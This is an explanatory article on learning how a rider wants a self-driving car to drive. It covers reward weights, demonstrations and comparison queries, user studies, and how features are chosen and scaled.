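# Learning how a person wants a self-driving car to drive by asking them to compare simulated rides

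## What is being learned, and from what kind of answer

Preference-based learning of driving style is a family of methods for finding out how a particular rider wants a self-driving car to drive. The rider watches pairs of short simulated rides and picks the better one from each pair. From these choices, a program works out how much the rider cares about speed, distance to other cars, smoothness and obedience to traffic rules, and engineers use the result to configure the software that drives the car. Robotics researchers took up the approach around 2017, mainly because people often find it hard to demonstrate the behaviour they want from a machine. Another reason was that the older approach, copying a person's driving, assumes that people want to be driven the way they drive, and they may not.

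A car is on a motorway with a limit of 110 km/h, behind a lorry doing 80. It can stay there, or it can wait for a wide gap in the next lane and overtake within the limit, or it can pull out at once into a small gap and run slightly over the limit for a few seconds. All three reach the destination, and the choice between them is a matter of driving style, which is the consistent way a driver or car trades speed, gaps, smoothness and rule-keeping against one another. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) notes more generally that many ways of driving avoid a collision and get the passenger there, and that people differ in which they choose.

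### Scoring three ways past a lorry

A trajectory is the path and speed of the car, moment by moment, over a short stretch of driving. Waiting, overtaking into the wide gap and overtaking into the small one are three trajectories from the same starting point. A feature is a number computed from a trajectory. Three features are enough for the lorry example: average speed over the next half minute, the smallest gap to any other vehicle, and the number of seconds above the speed limit.

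A weight fixes how much a feature counts in a rider's judgement, and a reward function is the formula that turns features and weights into a score. The simplest one multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. With $\xi$ for a trajectory, $f$ for the features and $w$ for the weights:

$$R(\xi) = w_{\text{speed}} f_{\text{speed}}(\xi) + w_{\text{gap}} f_{\text{gap}}(\xi) + w_{\text{over}} f_{\text{over}}(\xi)$$

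Three imaginary riders weigh the features differently. All of them give one point for each km/h of average speed. The moderate rider adds half a point for each metre of gap and subtracts three points for each second over the limit. The cautious rider adds two points per metre and also subtracts three per second. The hurried rider adds a fifth of a point per metre and subtracts only one per second. The feature values in the table are also invented.

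| Trajectory | Average speed (km/h) | Smallest gap (m) | Seconds over limit | Moderate rider's score | Cautious rider's score | Hurried rider's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the lorry | 80 | 45 | 0 | 102.5 | **170** | 89 |
| Overtake, wide gap | 95 | 35 | 0 | **112.5** | 165 | 102 |
| Overtake, small gap | 108 | 20 | 4 | 106 | 136 | **108** |

The moderate rider's score for the wide-gap overtake, for example, is 95 × 1 + 35 × 0.5 + 0 × (−3) = 112.5. The three score columns cover the same rides, but each rider has a different favourite.

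The weights determine how much of one feature a person would trade for another. Overtaking into the wide gap gains 15 km/h over waiting but gives up 10 metres, so anyone who values a metre at more than 1.5 km/h prefers to wait. Only the ratios between weights affect which trajectory scores highest, because doubling every weight doubles every score and leaves the order unchanged.

The planner is the part of the car's software that picks the trajectory to follow. One common design generates a set of candidate trajectories, scores each one and picks the best. *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022) describes a planner of this type. Its scores are costs, so lower is better, and they are based on features that cover travel speed, ride comfort, traffic rules and, most importantly, safety.

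Any self-driving car already has some trade-off built into it. The one safe trajectory it produces is the best one under some reward function, which either a designer wrote or a program learned from expert drivers (Basu, 2019, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*). The rider may prefer a different trade-off. In most of this research, engineers choose the features by hand and the program learns only their weights, which differ from rider to rider. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (Katz, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) describes this as the usual arrangement and proposes learning some of the features as well.

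Giving each rider a single fixed set of weights is a simplification. In Basu's example, a rider first wants the car to let another vehicle merge, then gets frustrated with how that vehicle behaves and wants to speed up and overtake it. No single trade-off between courtesy and speed fits both wishes, so Basu treats them as two reward functions, with the rider moving from one to the other.

### Recorded driving and answers to questions

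Few riders could say how many km/h they would give up for an extra metre of gap. Engineers can set the weights themselves and adjust them until the car drives acceptably, but *Learning Autonomous Driving Styles and Maneuvers from Expert Demonstration* calls this hand tuning tedious and reports that it typically produces subpar settings that do not generalise. The alternative is to infer the weights from how people drive or from which of two rides they choose.

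A demonstration is a recording of the person driving, from which a system infers what they want. This inference is called inverse reinforcement learning. A planner takes weights and returns a trajectory, while inverse reinforcement learning starts from the recorded trajectory and looks for weights that would have made it the best choice.

If the recording shows the wide-gap overtake and the driver chose the best available option, that trajectory must score higher than the other two. With the speed weight held at 1, it scores higher than waiting only if $w_{\text{gap}} < 1.5$, and higher than the small-gap overtake only if $15\,w_{\text{gap}} - 4\,w_{\text{over}} > 13$. The moderate rider's weights satisfy both inequalities, the cautious rider's violate the first, and the hurried rider's violate the second.

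Real drivers are less consistent than that, and one careless lane change should not rule out a set of weights. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* introduced a probabilistic version, designed for noisy, imperfect navigation and driving data. Here a driver may take any available trajectory, with probability proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, so higher-scoring trajectories are more likely but never certain. The program then searches for the weights that make the recorded driving most probable.

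The overall size of the weights now matters, because it determines how reliably the driver takes the best option. Dividing all the weights in the lorry example by ten makes the driver fairly erratic. The wide-gap overtake then has a probability of about 53% under the moderate rider's weights, 37% under the cautious rider's and 32% under the hurried rider's. One recording of that overtake barely separates the three sets of weights. Five independent recordings of it favour the moderate weights over the cautious ones by about six to one and over the hurried ones by about twelve to one.

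In a comparison query, the rider sees two trajectories in the same situation and says which one they prefer. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018) specifies that the situation includes the road and obstacles, the car's starting position, orientation and speed, and the movements of any other vehicles, so the two rides differ only in how the rider's own car drives.

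Suppose the rider compares waiting with the wide-gap overtake and picks waiting. Unless that choice was a slip, the rider's gap weight must be above 1.5. The answer gives no information about the weight on speeding, because neither ride breaks the limit. Learning about that weight requires a question that includes the small-gap overtake or another ride that exceeds the limit.

The main weakness of comparisons is that each answer tests the chosen trajectory against only one alternative, which somebody else selected, whereas a demonstration tests it against everything else the driver could have done at that moment. Basu, Singhal and Dragan accept that comparisons are far less informative than demonstrations, and much of the technical work on comparisons is meant to get more information from each answer.

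The case for using comparisons anyway is that people are able to make them. A rider can compare two fast overtakes without the skill or nerve to perform either. A demonstration, by contrast, shows how someone drives, which may not be how they want to be driven. In the 2017 simulator study by Basu, Yang and colleagues, participants tended to prefer a car that drove more defensively than they did.

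### Where the methods came from

Learning from demonstrations is the older approach. Ng and Russell introduced inverse reinforcement learning as a way to extract a reward function from behaviour they assumed was optimal. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave driving as an example of a task where it is hard to specify exactly how to trade off different aims, and used the method to learn five styles of driving on a simulated highway. By the mid-2010s researchers were applying it to real cars. Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015) learned individual styles from recordings of highway driving. According to the review of this work in *A Study on Learning and Simulating Personalized Car-Following Driving Style* (2022), their method produced distinct average acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) for two users. This is a small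 sample, but the result suggested that learned weights could capture a personal style. These studies all assumed that a person's own driving was the right target.

Learning weights by asking questions developed in decision analysis, which dealt mainly with business and public policy. Designers of recommender systems, programs that suggest products to a user, later adopted it. Boutilier, Regan and Viappiani (2010), in *Simultaneous Elicitation of Preference Features and Utility*, use the same kind of weighted sum, for which they cite Keeney and Raiffa (1976). Their example is choosing a car to buy, scored on fuel consumption, engine size and colour. They also stress that a good recommendation often needs only rough knowledge of the weights, and that some answers are not worth the effort of getting them. Comparisons came to robotics through machine learning. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017),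 in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, built on label ranking, the problem of learning to put options in order, and used choices between two trajectories to learn reward functions for simulated driving. Because the options were continuous movements of a car among other moving cars, the program had to construct them rather than pick them from a catalogue. In her thesis of the same year, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), Sadigh contrasts asking people to rate the safety of a manoeuvre from 1 to 10 with her own method, which asks only whether one trajectory is more or less safe than another.

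### Supervising the car or riding in it

The term "self-driving car" covers both driver assistance and driverless services. With driver assistance, such as lane keeping, the car steers, brakes or keeps its distance, but the person in the driver's seat must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. In a driverless service, the rider is a passenger who doesn't have to supervise, may have no controls within reach and may not hold a licence. Some cars fall in between, driving themselves along a highway but signalling the person to take over when the highway ends.

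Whether someone is supervising the car or only riding in it affects what their answer means. Someone supervising an assistance system may want a bigger gap behind a lorry because they need time to notice a mistake and brake. A passenger who asks for the same gap may simply dislike looking at the back of a lorry. Both answers produce the same weight, but only the supervisor's reason disappears when they no longer have to supervise. Being in control also seems to change what people want. Horswill and McKenna (1999), cited by Basu, Yang and colleagues, found that people prefer lower speeds when they are not in control of the driving. It would be unwise to use weights learned in one role for the other without checking them again.

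In most legal systems, a supervising driver who lets the car exceed the speed limit to pass the lorry is still the one driving, and can expect the fine. When a passenger in a driverless taxi expresses the same preference, the company running the service has to decide whether to act on it, and is responsible for the result. The company may have nothing to learn from except a new customer's answers, whereas the owner of an assistance system also drives the car by hand, so recordings of their driving may already exist.

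### The order of the work

Learning a rider's weights involves a series of decisions, each of which limits the later ones. Engineers first choose the source of evidence, which can be demonstrations, comparisons, reactions during the ride, or a mixture. They then choose the features, since no answer can reveal a preference about something that nobody measures. Next they need a response model, which is the assumed probability that a rider with given weights picks each option. Without one, a single mistaken click would count as a firm preference. They also use the model to work out which question to ask next and when further questions are no longer worthwhile. They then design a display that lets the rider perceive what the question is about, since a 15-metre difference in gap that is obvious from the passenger seat can be impossible to notice on a screen that shows the road from above. After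 that, they set the requirements that every permitted trajectory must meet, whatever the rider prefers. Finally, they test, in simulation and then in the car, whether the rider likes the driving that the learned weights produce and whether that driving is safe, which need separate evidence.

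## Deciding whether to use demonstrations, comparisons or feedback during the ride

The easiest evidence to collect about a rider is their own driving, which a car with a steering wheel can record. A month of commuting covers more situations than anyone would be willing to answer questions about. The case for copying those recordings rests on the assumption that people want to be driven the way they drive. Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, call this the dominant presumption, though researchers seldom state it outright. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STAGE*, still start from the claim that people would expect a self-driving system to drive much as they do.

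### The 2017 test of copying

Basu and colleagues tested the assumption in 2017 with 15 students, twelve of them aged 18 to 24. In the first session, each participant drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator with a steering wheel, pedals and a projection screen. In the second session, at a later date, they rode as passengers through parts of the same route in four cars with different driving styles: their own, another participant's, and an aggressive and a defensive style that the researchers had recorded for the study.

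Nobody knew that one of the cars was replaying their own driving. In pilot runs, though, people had recognised their driving from the simulator's quirks, such as a stop that came too early because the brake was stiff. To prevent this, the team adjusted the brake and steering, changed the scenery, shuffled the order of the tasks and cars, and smoothed some of the side-to-side wobble out of the expressway recordings.

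Each car performed four test tasks. In task 1, the car had to change lanes because the one ahead was slowing, then return to its original lane. Task 2 added a fast car coming up in the other lane and a steady stream of traffic to merge back into. Task 3 was a left turn after a stop at a light, and task 4 was a right turn on green. After each task, participants rated every style on seven-point scales for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving. The researchers treated the style rated highest for everyday use as the preferred one. To put all the styles on one scale, they computed a defensiveness score from features such as turning speed, braking distance and time headway (the gap to the car in front divided by one's own speed, in seconds).

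Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one task. Overall, the preferred styles were more defensive than the participants' own driving (p = .0121). On each task, between 46% and 67% of participants failed to recognise their own driving. The defensiveness of the style they preferred correlated at .86 with that of the style they thought was theirs, but perceived and actual own style correlated at only .40.

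Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car that drives the way they think they drive. But participants rated preference and similarity in the same interview, and someone who has just enjoyed a ride may well decide that it resembles their own driving. The study cannot separate these two explanations. Either way, a recording of a person's own driving is a poor guide to the ride they would choose.

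The p-value makes the evidence for this look stronger than it is. The test treated each participant's result on each task as a separate data point, with extra points where someone gave two styles the same top rating. That makes about 60 points from 15 people, but one person's four answers are not independent. Also, six of the 15 never preferred another style to their own, although they had four to choose from and did not know which one was theirs. Finally, a participant's "own style" meant how they drove in the simulator, and those with a year or less of driving experience could not handle the simulator properly.

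The effect was significant only on tasks 2 and 3, and on task 1 the average choice was more aggressive than the participants' own driving. Part of the reason is that the "defensive" car on task 1 was only slightly defensive. It scored −0.22, where zero is roughly the average participant because the researchers standardised the scores across participants. Several participants had driven more defensively than that car and still preferred it. One of them complained about a replay of their own driving, saying "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". A designer therefore cannot correct a copied style by subtracting a fixed amount of aggression, because on some manoeuvres people may want less caution than they show when driving.

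This evidence counts against copying demonstrations, but it doesn't directly support comparison queries. Participants rated four ready-made styles, answered no pairwise questions, and never rode in a car that had learned from their answers. The style they preferred was the best of four and may not have been close to what they wanted. A direct test would be to learn one set of weights from a person's driving and another from their answers to comparison queries, then let them ride with both without knowing which was which.

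Haselberger and colleagues also found a preference for gentler driving. They used a simulator with a moving platform to study how a car takes bends and positions itself in the lane on rural roads. They recruited 42 people, but ten dropped out with motion sickness. The other 32 experienced four driving styles, including an imitation of their own, in two kinds of weather. These participants tended to prefer a more passive style, and the study could not confirm that people like an imitation of their own driving best.

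### What a person's own driving still predicts

Survey evidence suggests that one gentle setting would not suit everyone, so it is still useful to learn each person's preference. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* (2021) describes a survey of 352 people, who answered 46 questions about how they drive and how they would expect a self-driving car to handle the same situations. Most wanted the car to drive less aggressively than they do, but how aggressive they wanted it to be still depended on how aggressively they drove. Men, for example, reported more aggressive driving than women and expected a slightly more aggressive car. Respondents who trusted or somewhat trusted artificial intelligence and self-driving cars wanted a car that matched their own driving.

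However, the survey compares how people say they drive with how they expect the car to drive, and nobody recorded their actual driving. If they misjudge their own driving as badly as Basu's participants did, a match between the two descriptions is weak evidence that they would enjoy a car that drives as they really do. The survey also found no significant difference for the trusting group, which is weaker than evidence that the two descriptions were the same. It does suggest that some of the demand for caution comes from distrust of the machine. If so, that demand may fade as a rider gets used to the car, and an answer from the first week may need checking a few months later.

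Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) recorded people's driving as well as asking them about it. Their system, MAVERIC, learns a compact description of someone's driving from a session at the wheel, copies that driving, and can make the copy more or less aggressive. They trained it on 30 people and tested it on another 24 in a moving simulator, on a two-lane highway with light traffic. Each of the 24 drove first and then rode in four cars. One was the copy. Two were versions of the copy, one 15 points more aggressive and one 15 points less, on a questionnaire scale of aggressive driving that runs from 11 to 55. The fourth kept the person's level of aggression but changed other habits. The copies were fairly accurate, at 93.6% for speed and about 80% for time headway.

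More than 20% of the 24 participants (at least five people) preferred the aggressive version, and more than 25% (at least seven) preferred the cautious one, so the preference for caution is far from universal. People who described themselves as fast drivers tended to rate the aggressive version above the copy for competence and trustworthiness, contrary to the 2017 result, while conscientious people leaned towards the cautious version. Schrum and colleagues conclude that the best style for someone depends on both their driving and their personality. They call this part of the analysis exploratory, and it should be treated that way, because it consists of many correlations across 24 people and a few would look significant by chance.

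The wider literature is similarly split. Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, cite two papers that found everyone prefers defensive automation and two that found aggressive drivers prefer aggressive automation. They point out that the results are hard to compare because the studies used different scenarios and mostly put people in simulators or passenger seats. A person's own driving is probably a useful first guess at how they want the car to drive, but the size of the error, and sometimes its direction, depends on the person and the manoeuvre, so it is still necessary to ask them what they prefer.

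### Starting from a demonstration and correcting it with comparisons

DemPref, a method that Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, introduced, does exactly this. The program first uses one or more demonstrations to decide which weights are plausible. It then asks the rider comparison queries and revises those probabilities after each answer:

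$$P(w \mid \text{demonstrations, answers}) \;\propto\; P(w)\times P(\text{demonstrations} \mid w)\times P(\text{answers} \mid w)$$

$P(w)$ is the probability of a set of weights before any evidence. The other two terms are the probabilities that someone with those weights would have driven that way and given those answers.

The lorry example shows how the two kinds of evidence combine. Suppose the program starts with the moderate, cautious and hurried weights equally likely, again divided by ten to allow for error, and records the rider overtaking into the wide gap. Using the probabilities already worked out for that manoeuvre, it gives the moderate weights a probability of 43%, the cautious ones 30% and the hurried ones 26%. It then shows the rider two simulated rides, one waiting behind the lorry and the other making the same wide-gap overtake, and the rider picks waiting. With the same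 allowance for error, a moderate rider would pick waiting 27% of the time, a cautious rider 62% and a hurried rider 21%. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities and rescaling gives the cautious weights 52%, the moderate ones 32% and the hurried ones 16%. A second answer that favoured caution as strongly would raise the probability of the cautious weights to 73%.

This rider overtakes when driving but prefers to wait when being driven, and one answer was enough to make the cautious weights the more probable ones. If the program had started from five recordings of the overtake, it would have needed three such answers. More demonstrations help only if, on average, they reflect how the rider wants to be driven. If they all differ from that in the same way, each new one makes the wrong weights more probable.

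Engineers can guard against this by giving demonstrations less influence. DemPref has a setting that multiplies the score of a demonstrated trajectory before the program converts that score into a probability. *Learning reward functions from diverse sources of human feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2021), a longer treatment of the method, uses a multiplier of 0.02 in most of its experiments. The equivalent multiplier for answers is 1.

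In a simple driving simulation, the program got as close to the true weights with one demonstration and 10 comparison queries as it did with 30 queries and no demonstration. Needing fewer queries is useful because each answer carries at most one bit of information. Two more demonstrations helped only during the first ten or so queries. On a simulated robot arm, three demonstrations gave worse results than one, which Bıyık and colleagues attributed to the lower quality of demonstrations on that task.

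These driving results are a best case, however. The experiment used a simulated rider instead of people. The researchers chose the rider's true weights, computed a demonstration that scored as highly as possible under them, and generated the answers from the same weights. The simulated rider therefore drove exactly as they wanted to be driven, an assumption the 2017 study had questioned. For a real person who drives harder than they like to be driven, the demonstration would save fewer questions, and trusting it heavily could even increase the number needed.

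Bıyık and colleagues also prove that demonstrations should come before comparison questions. A demonstration provides the same information whenever it is collected, but questions chosen using it are at least as informative as questions chosen without it. The advantage was consistent but small in their simulations, so a team that has already asked its questions can add a demonstration afterwards and lose little.

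The test with real people used a physical robot arm. Fifteen participants trained it to reach a target while avoiding an obstacle and staying low, once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparison queries. They judged that the mixed method did the task better and said they would rather use it again. The arm trained only on demonstrations sometimes did not reach for the target. It had put so much weight on avoiding the obstacle that staying still scored higher than reaching when the obstacle was closer than in training. A car could similarly fail to merge in traffic denser than any in the recorded demonstrations. The study is also weaker evidence about driving because participants steered the arm from a keyboard, which many found hard, whereas most car owners can drive. Participants did not rate the mixed method as easier to use, and they waited about 45 seconds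 for the program to compute each question.

Palan and colleagues also tried a variant that suits driving well. It includes the demonstration as an extra option in the next question, then uses the trajectory the person ranks highest as the extra option in the question after that. In the driving simulation, when the demonstration was poor, this variant made as much progress in 10 questions as the ordinary version did in well over 25. For a car, the rider would rank their own overtake, unlabelled, alongside two alternatives. If the rider keeps ranking it below the others, the engineers learn early that the recordings are a bad guide to what this person wants.

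The starting estimate can come from driving data instead of from the rider. In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles*, Theiner, Hirt and colleagues (2025) used real-world driving data to build a virtual decision maker, which stands in for the passenger and steers the program towards promising settings before the real passenger is asked to choose. In simulation, this found a good style faster and proposed fewer inadequate ones. Avoiding inadequate proposals matters in a real car, where a bad one means an unpleasant ride. A taxi service could use other people's driving in this way for a customer it knows nothing about.

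To save human effort, Liu and colleagues wrote rules to compare the driving style in pairs of recordings, instead of asking a rider. Their system learns from those comparisons where a driver sits on a scale of styles. This measures how the person drives but provides no evidence about what they want as a passenger, even though the data are comparisons.

### Learning from corrections at the wheel

Someone supervising an assistance system gives feedback whenever they press a pedal or change the set speed. In a 2024 study, Schwager and colleagues lent Porsche employees a test car for a week of commuting. The car controlled its own speed, using map data to slow down for bends and lower speed limits, while the driver steered. After each intervention, the driver spoke the reason into a phone. The usable data came from 17 people, who drove 4,334 km and made 3,335 annotations, or about one every 100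 seconds.

In the largest group of interventions, the system was working as designed, but the driver wanted something else, such as a higher speed through a bend. People who intervened more were less satisfied with the system, and all 17 agreed that they would be happier if they had to intervene less. Thirteen were satisfied with the car's behaviour when they did not intervene, three were neutral and one was not satisfied. A learning program can therefore treat the absence of an intervention only as mild approval.

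The follow-up paper, *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues, 2026), describes a system that learns from these corrections. The system stores a planned speed for each point on a familiar route. Suppose it plans 80 km/h through a bend, and the driver presses the accelerator and holds 90 between the 1,000- and 1,100-metre marks. People react late, so the system extends the correction backwards by half its length, to the 950-metre mark, though never by more than three seconds' driving. People also overreact, so it averages the planned and driven speeds and smooths the result. On the next drive, the car takes the bend at about 85. If the driver pushes it to 90 again, the plan rises to 87.5, and so on until the driver stops correcting it. The system adopts changes to the set speed in full, without averaging,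 even where they take the car over the speed limit.

The researchers tested the learning version on 43 regular users of driver assistance, in a moving simulator with 4.5 km of curvy rural road. Everyone first made three drives with the ordinary version, intervening as they liked on the first two and not at all on the third. They then did the same with the learning version, which had already learned from their second drive. General satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and satisfaction with the car's speeds rose from 3.06 to 4.14. Forty of the 43 rated the learning version's speeds higher. The share of driving time when an intervention was in effect fell from 55% to 23%.

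These are large improvements, but everyone made the drives in the same order, so by the time they reached the learning version they had more practice with the road, the simulator and the controls. The study had no group that made all six drives with the ordinary version, so it can't show how much of the gain came from practice alone. The intervention figure also measures time rather than the number of actions. One press of the lever on the ordinary version counts for as long as the changed speed stays in force, while the learning version carries the change over to the next drive, where it no longer counts. This is convenient for the driver, but it makes the drop in the number of actions hard to judge.

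The study also found problems with this kind of learning. The program learned from every intervention, including accidental ones, and participants were irritated at having to overwrite mistakes. Several rated the ordinary version higher overall even though they preferred the learned speeds, mainly because the car did not explain why it was driving above or below the speed on the display. On real roads, the program would also have to ignore interventions that do not reflect the person's preferences, such as braking for a red light that the system cannot handle.

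The program learns a speed for each place but no weights that would explain it, so what it learns doesn't carry over to roads the driver has not used. The data also don't show whether the driver wanted 90 in that bend because they like cornering or because the bend is wider than the map suggests. A passenger in a driverless taxi has no pedals, so this form of the method can't be used there.

### Choosing a source

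None of these experiments tested demonstrations, comparisons and corrections against one another with the same riders in a real car, so the choice depends on each method's known errors. For someone who owns a car with an assistance system, it makes sense to use existing recordings of their driving as a first guess, but give them little weight. Comparisons can then be used for manoeuvres where people seem to want something different from what they do themselves, such as lane changes in traffic, and corrections for the details of driving on familiar roads. For a new taxi customer, the system has to start from an estimate based on other people and learn mostly from comparisons.

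| Source | What it costs | What it reveals | How its typical failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | Almost nothing if the rider already drives the car; otherwise a driving session, which a non-driver cannot provide | How the person handles many situations when they are in control | The copy is accurate, but the rider finds it too pushy or too timid and may not recognise it as their own driving |
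| Comparison queries | The rider's attention for each question, computing time, and a display good enough to judge from | Which of two rides the person prefers, including rides they could not or would not drive | Answers contradict each other, or the weights are still vague after many questions |
| A demonstration, then comparisons | One recording and perhaps ten or more questions | A rough trade-off early on, then where the person's wishes depart from their driving | Answers keep pulling away from the first estimate, and extra recordings make the result worse |
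| A copy with adjustable aggressiveness | A driving session and several test rides | Whether the person wants more or less aggression than their own | No single setting suits both a lane change in traffic and a turn in town |
| Corrections during the ride | No extra sessions, but the car needs controls, and the rider has to experience the unwanted behaviour first | Where on a known route the car's speed is wrong, and in which direction | Corrections do not become rarer with repeated drives, or the car repeats an accidental one |

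## Choosing the features the questions will measure

A rider may want a car that is efficient, comfortable and never too close to other cars, but a planner can't use these preferences until engineers turn them into numbers computed from a trajectory. "Efficient" usually becomes average speed. "Close" can become the smallest gap during the ride or the average time headway, which also depends on speed. A 30-metre gap is a time headway of 1.35 seconds at 80 km/h but only 1 second at 108 km/h. For the 2017 simulator study, Basu measured closeness in several ways, including average distance and time headway while following a car and during the lane change, and the gap to the car behind when merging back.

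Comfort is usually measured as jerk or a count of hard braking. *LLM-MLFFN* (2026), which sorts recorded driving into styles, reports that average jerk captures smoothness and that counts of hard braking and hard acceleration are among the best measures for telling aggressive drivers from conservative ones. Lane position is the car's offset from the centre of its lane. The signals in *DriveDNA* (2026), a large dataset of everyday driving, are a ready-made starting list that also includes path curvature and time-to-contact, the seconds left before two vehicles would meet. However, passengers may not judge a ride by the measures that separate drivers well.

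How a program summarises a signal over the whole ride also matters. Suppose a car follows at 40 metres for 28 seconds and at 8 metres for two seconds. Its average gap is about 38 metres, the same as if it had stayed at 38 metres throughout, but most riders would remember the two seconds at 8 metres. The smallest gap captures that moment but ignores the rest of the ride.

Each feature adds a term to the reward function, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) warns that too many terms make the function harder to tune and can send conflicting signals. Learning each extra weight also requires more answers from the person. However, a single score for aggressiveness cannot represent someone who likes speed but hates tailgating.

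### The seven features of the 2018 driving study

In a 2018 study, Basu and colleagues asked riders to compare two rides and name the feature behind their choice. They used seven features that a rider could understand.

| Feature | How the program computes it | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Lane centre | Highest at the centre of a lane, with an exponential fall to either side | Staying in the middle of a lane |
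| Road edge | A penalty that grows towards the edge and is greatest at the edge and beyond | Staying well inside the road |
| Heading | Alignment between the car and the road | Pointing along the road |
| Other cars | A penalty for closeness, with a zone that stretches further along the other car's direction of travel than to its sides | Keeping clear of traffic |
| Speed | Rises gently towards a maximum speed | Making progress |
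| Right lane | Highest in the right-hand lane | Choosing the right-hand lane |
| Reversing | A penalty for backward motion | Driving forwards |

Some of these features have little to do with driving style. Nobody wants to be driven backwards, but the simulator can generate such rides, so the reward function needs a term that penalizes them. Riders are more likely to differ in the speed, lane position and distance to other cars they prefer. The list omits acceleration, jerk and braking, so it can't represent a rider who mainly wants smooth stops.

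In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Knox, Allievi and colleagues argue that a reward function should measure the outcomes people want and leave out advice on how to achieve them. They count staying near the lane centre as advice, but it may be an outcome for passengers who dislike riding close to the line. If a rider minds only when there is a lorry on the other side of the line, the right feature is the distance to the lorry.

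The formula matters as much as the name. The collision-avoidance feature that Katz and colleagues used is

$$-\exp\left[-(7\,\Delta x^2 + 3\,\Delta y^2)\right]$$

where $\Delta x$ is the sideways distance between the centres of the two cars and $\Delta y$ the distance along the road. In their units, lanes are 0.17 apart. A car exactly alongside another in the next lane therefore gets a penalty of 0.82, when the penalty for being in the same place is 1. A rider who doesn't mind overtaking will seem not to mind collisions much either, because one weight covers both.

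### Putting features on comparable scales

The moderate rider in the lorry example gave one point per km/h, half a point per metre of gap and minus three points per second over the limit. These weights don't show which feature matters most, because each depends on the unit used. Measuring speeding in minutes would change its weight to −180 without changing the rider's preferences. The features can be compared by multiplying each weight's size by the feature's range across the three rides. Speed varies by 28 km/h, the gap by 25 metres and the time over the limit by 4 seconds, which gives 28 points for speed, 12.5 for the gap and 12 for speeding. Speed therefore matters most in these rides, even though speeding has the largest weight, and the gap and speeding matter about equally.

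Designers usually divide each feature by its typical range before learning starts, so that the features have similar scales. Katz and colleagues scaled each feature so that its average over a ride stays between -1 and 1. Scaling affects how fast the program learns. Many programs limit the overall size of the weights and begin by treating every combination within that limit as equally likely. If one feature is a gap in centimetres, almost all of those combinations describe a rider who cares about little except the gap, and the program needs many answers to correct this.

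The range of each feature's values should come from ordinary rides. For example, Katz and colleagues' speed feature is $-(v-1)^2$, where $v$ is the car's speed and 1 is the target. The feature is −0.01 when the car drives at 90% of the target speed and −4 when it reverses at the target speed, which is 400 times as large a penalty. If the range includes reversing, the difference between a brisk ride and a relaxed one is a tiny fraction of it.

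### Features that move together

In the lorry example, the faster rides also have smaller gaps. Suppose this holds in every question, so that each extra 10 km/h comes with 0.4 seconds less time headway. Writing $w_v$ for the weight on speed and $w_h$ for the weight on headway, the difference in score between any two rides is

$$w_v\,\Delta v + w_h\,\Delta h = (w_v - 0.04\,w_h)\,\Delta v$$

The answers depend only on the combination in brackets, which equals 0.6 for a rider with a speed weight of 1 and a headway weight of 10. It also equals 0.6 for a rider with weights of 0.6 and 0, who doesn't care about headway, and for one with weights of 1.4 and 20. All three give the same answers with the same probabilities, so more questions of this kind would not separate them. A question that varies the headway but not the speed would separate them. If the riders compare following a lorry at 1 second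 with following it at 2 seconds, both at the lorry's speed, the longer headway is worth 10 points to the first rider, nothing to the second and 20 to the third.

The confusion does harm only when speed and headway stop being linked on the road, because until then all three sets of weights pick the same trajectory. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) describes a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program can learn to run right instead of to get the coin.

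In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) showed that a learned reward function can predict comparisons accurately and still train a robot badly. They trained neural networks on 52,326 comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, using a known formula to generate the answers. On the task of reaching for a target, the learned reward function predicted 96.6% of new comparisons correctly, but a robot trained to maximise it succeeded only 10% of the time, against 83% for a robot trained on the true formula. On a feeding task, the learned function rewarded reducing the signed distance from spoon to mouth, which worked in the training data because spoons nearly always approached from the front. The robot trained on it moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the head.

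A driving program with seven weights is much less prone to such errors than a neural network. Still, a planner searches for the highest-scoring trajectory, which may be a kind of ride that no question covered. Accurately predicting a person's answers to more questions of the same kind is therefore weak evidence that the features are right.

A weight near zero can also mislead. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) points out that demonstrations alone can't distinguish a feature the person doesn't care about from one they weren't attending to. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) starts from methods that detect these ambiguous features in the teaching data, then uses targeted comparisons to determine which explanation applies. For a car, a comparison could show two rides that differ only in lane position.

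### When the rider cares about something unmeasured

Suppose a rider gives one point per km/h and subtracts eight for each hard brake, but the feature set contains only speed and gap. Two rides have equal gaps, but one averages 100 km/h with two hard brakes and the other averages 90 with none. The rider scores them 84 and 90, so they pick the slower ride. The only difference the program can measure is speed, so it lowers the speed weight. If fast rides keep including hard braking, the weight ends up negative, and the planner will drive slowly on an empty motorway even though the rider would like to go faster.

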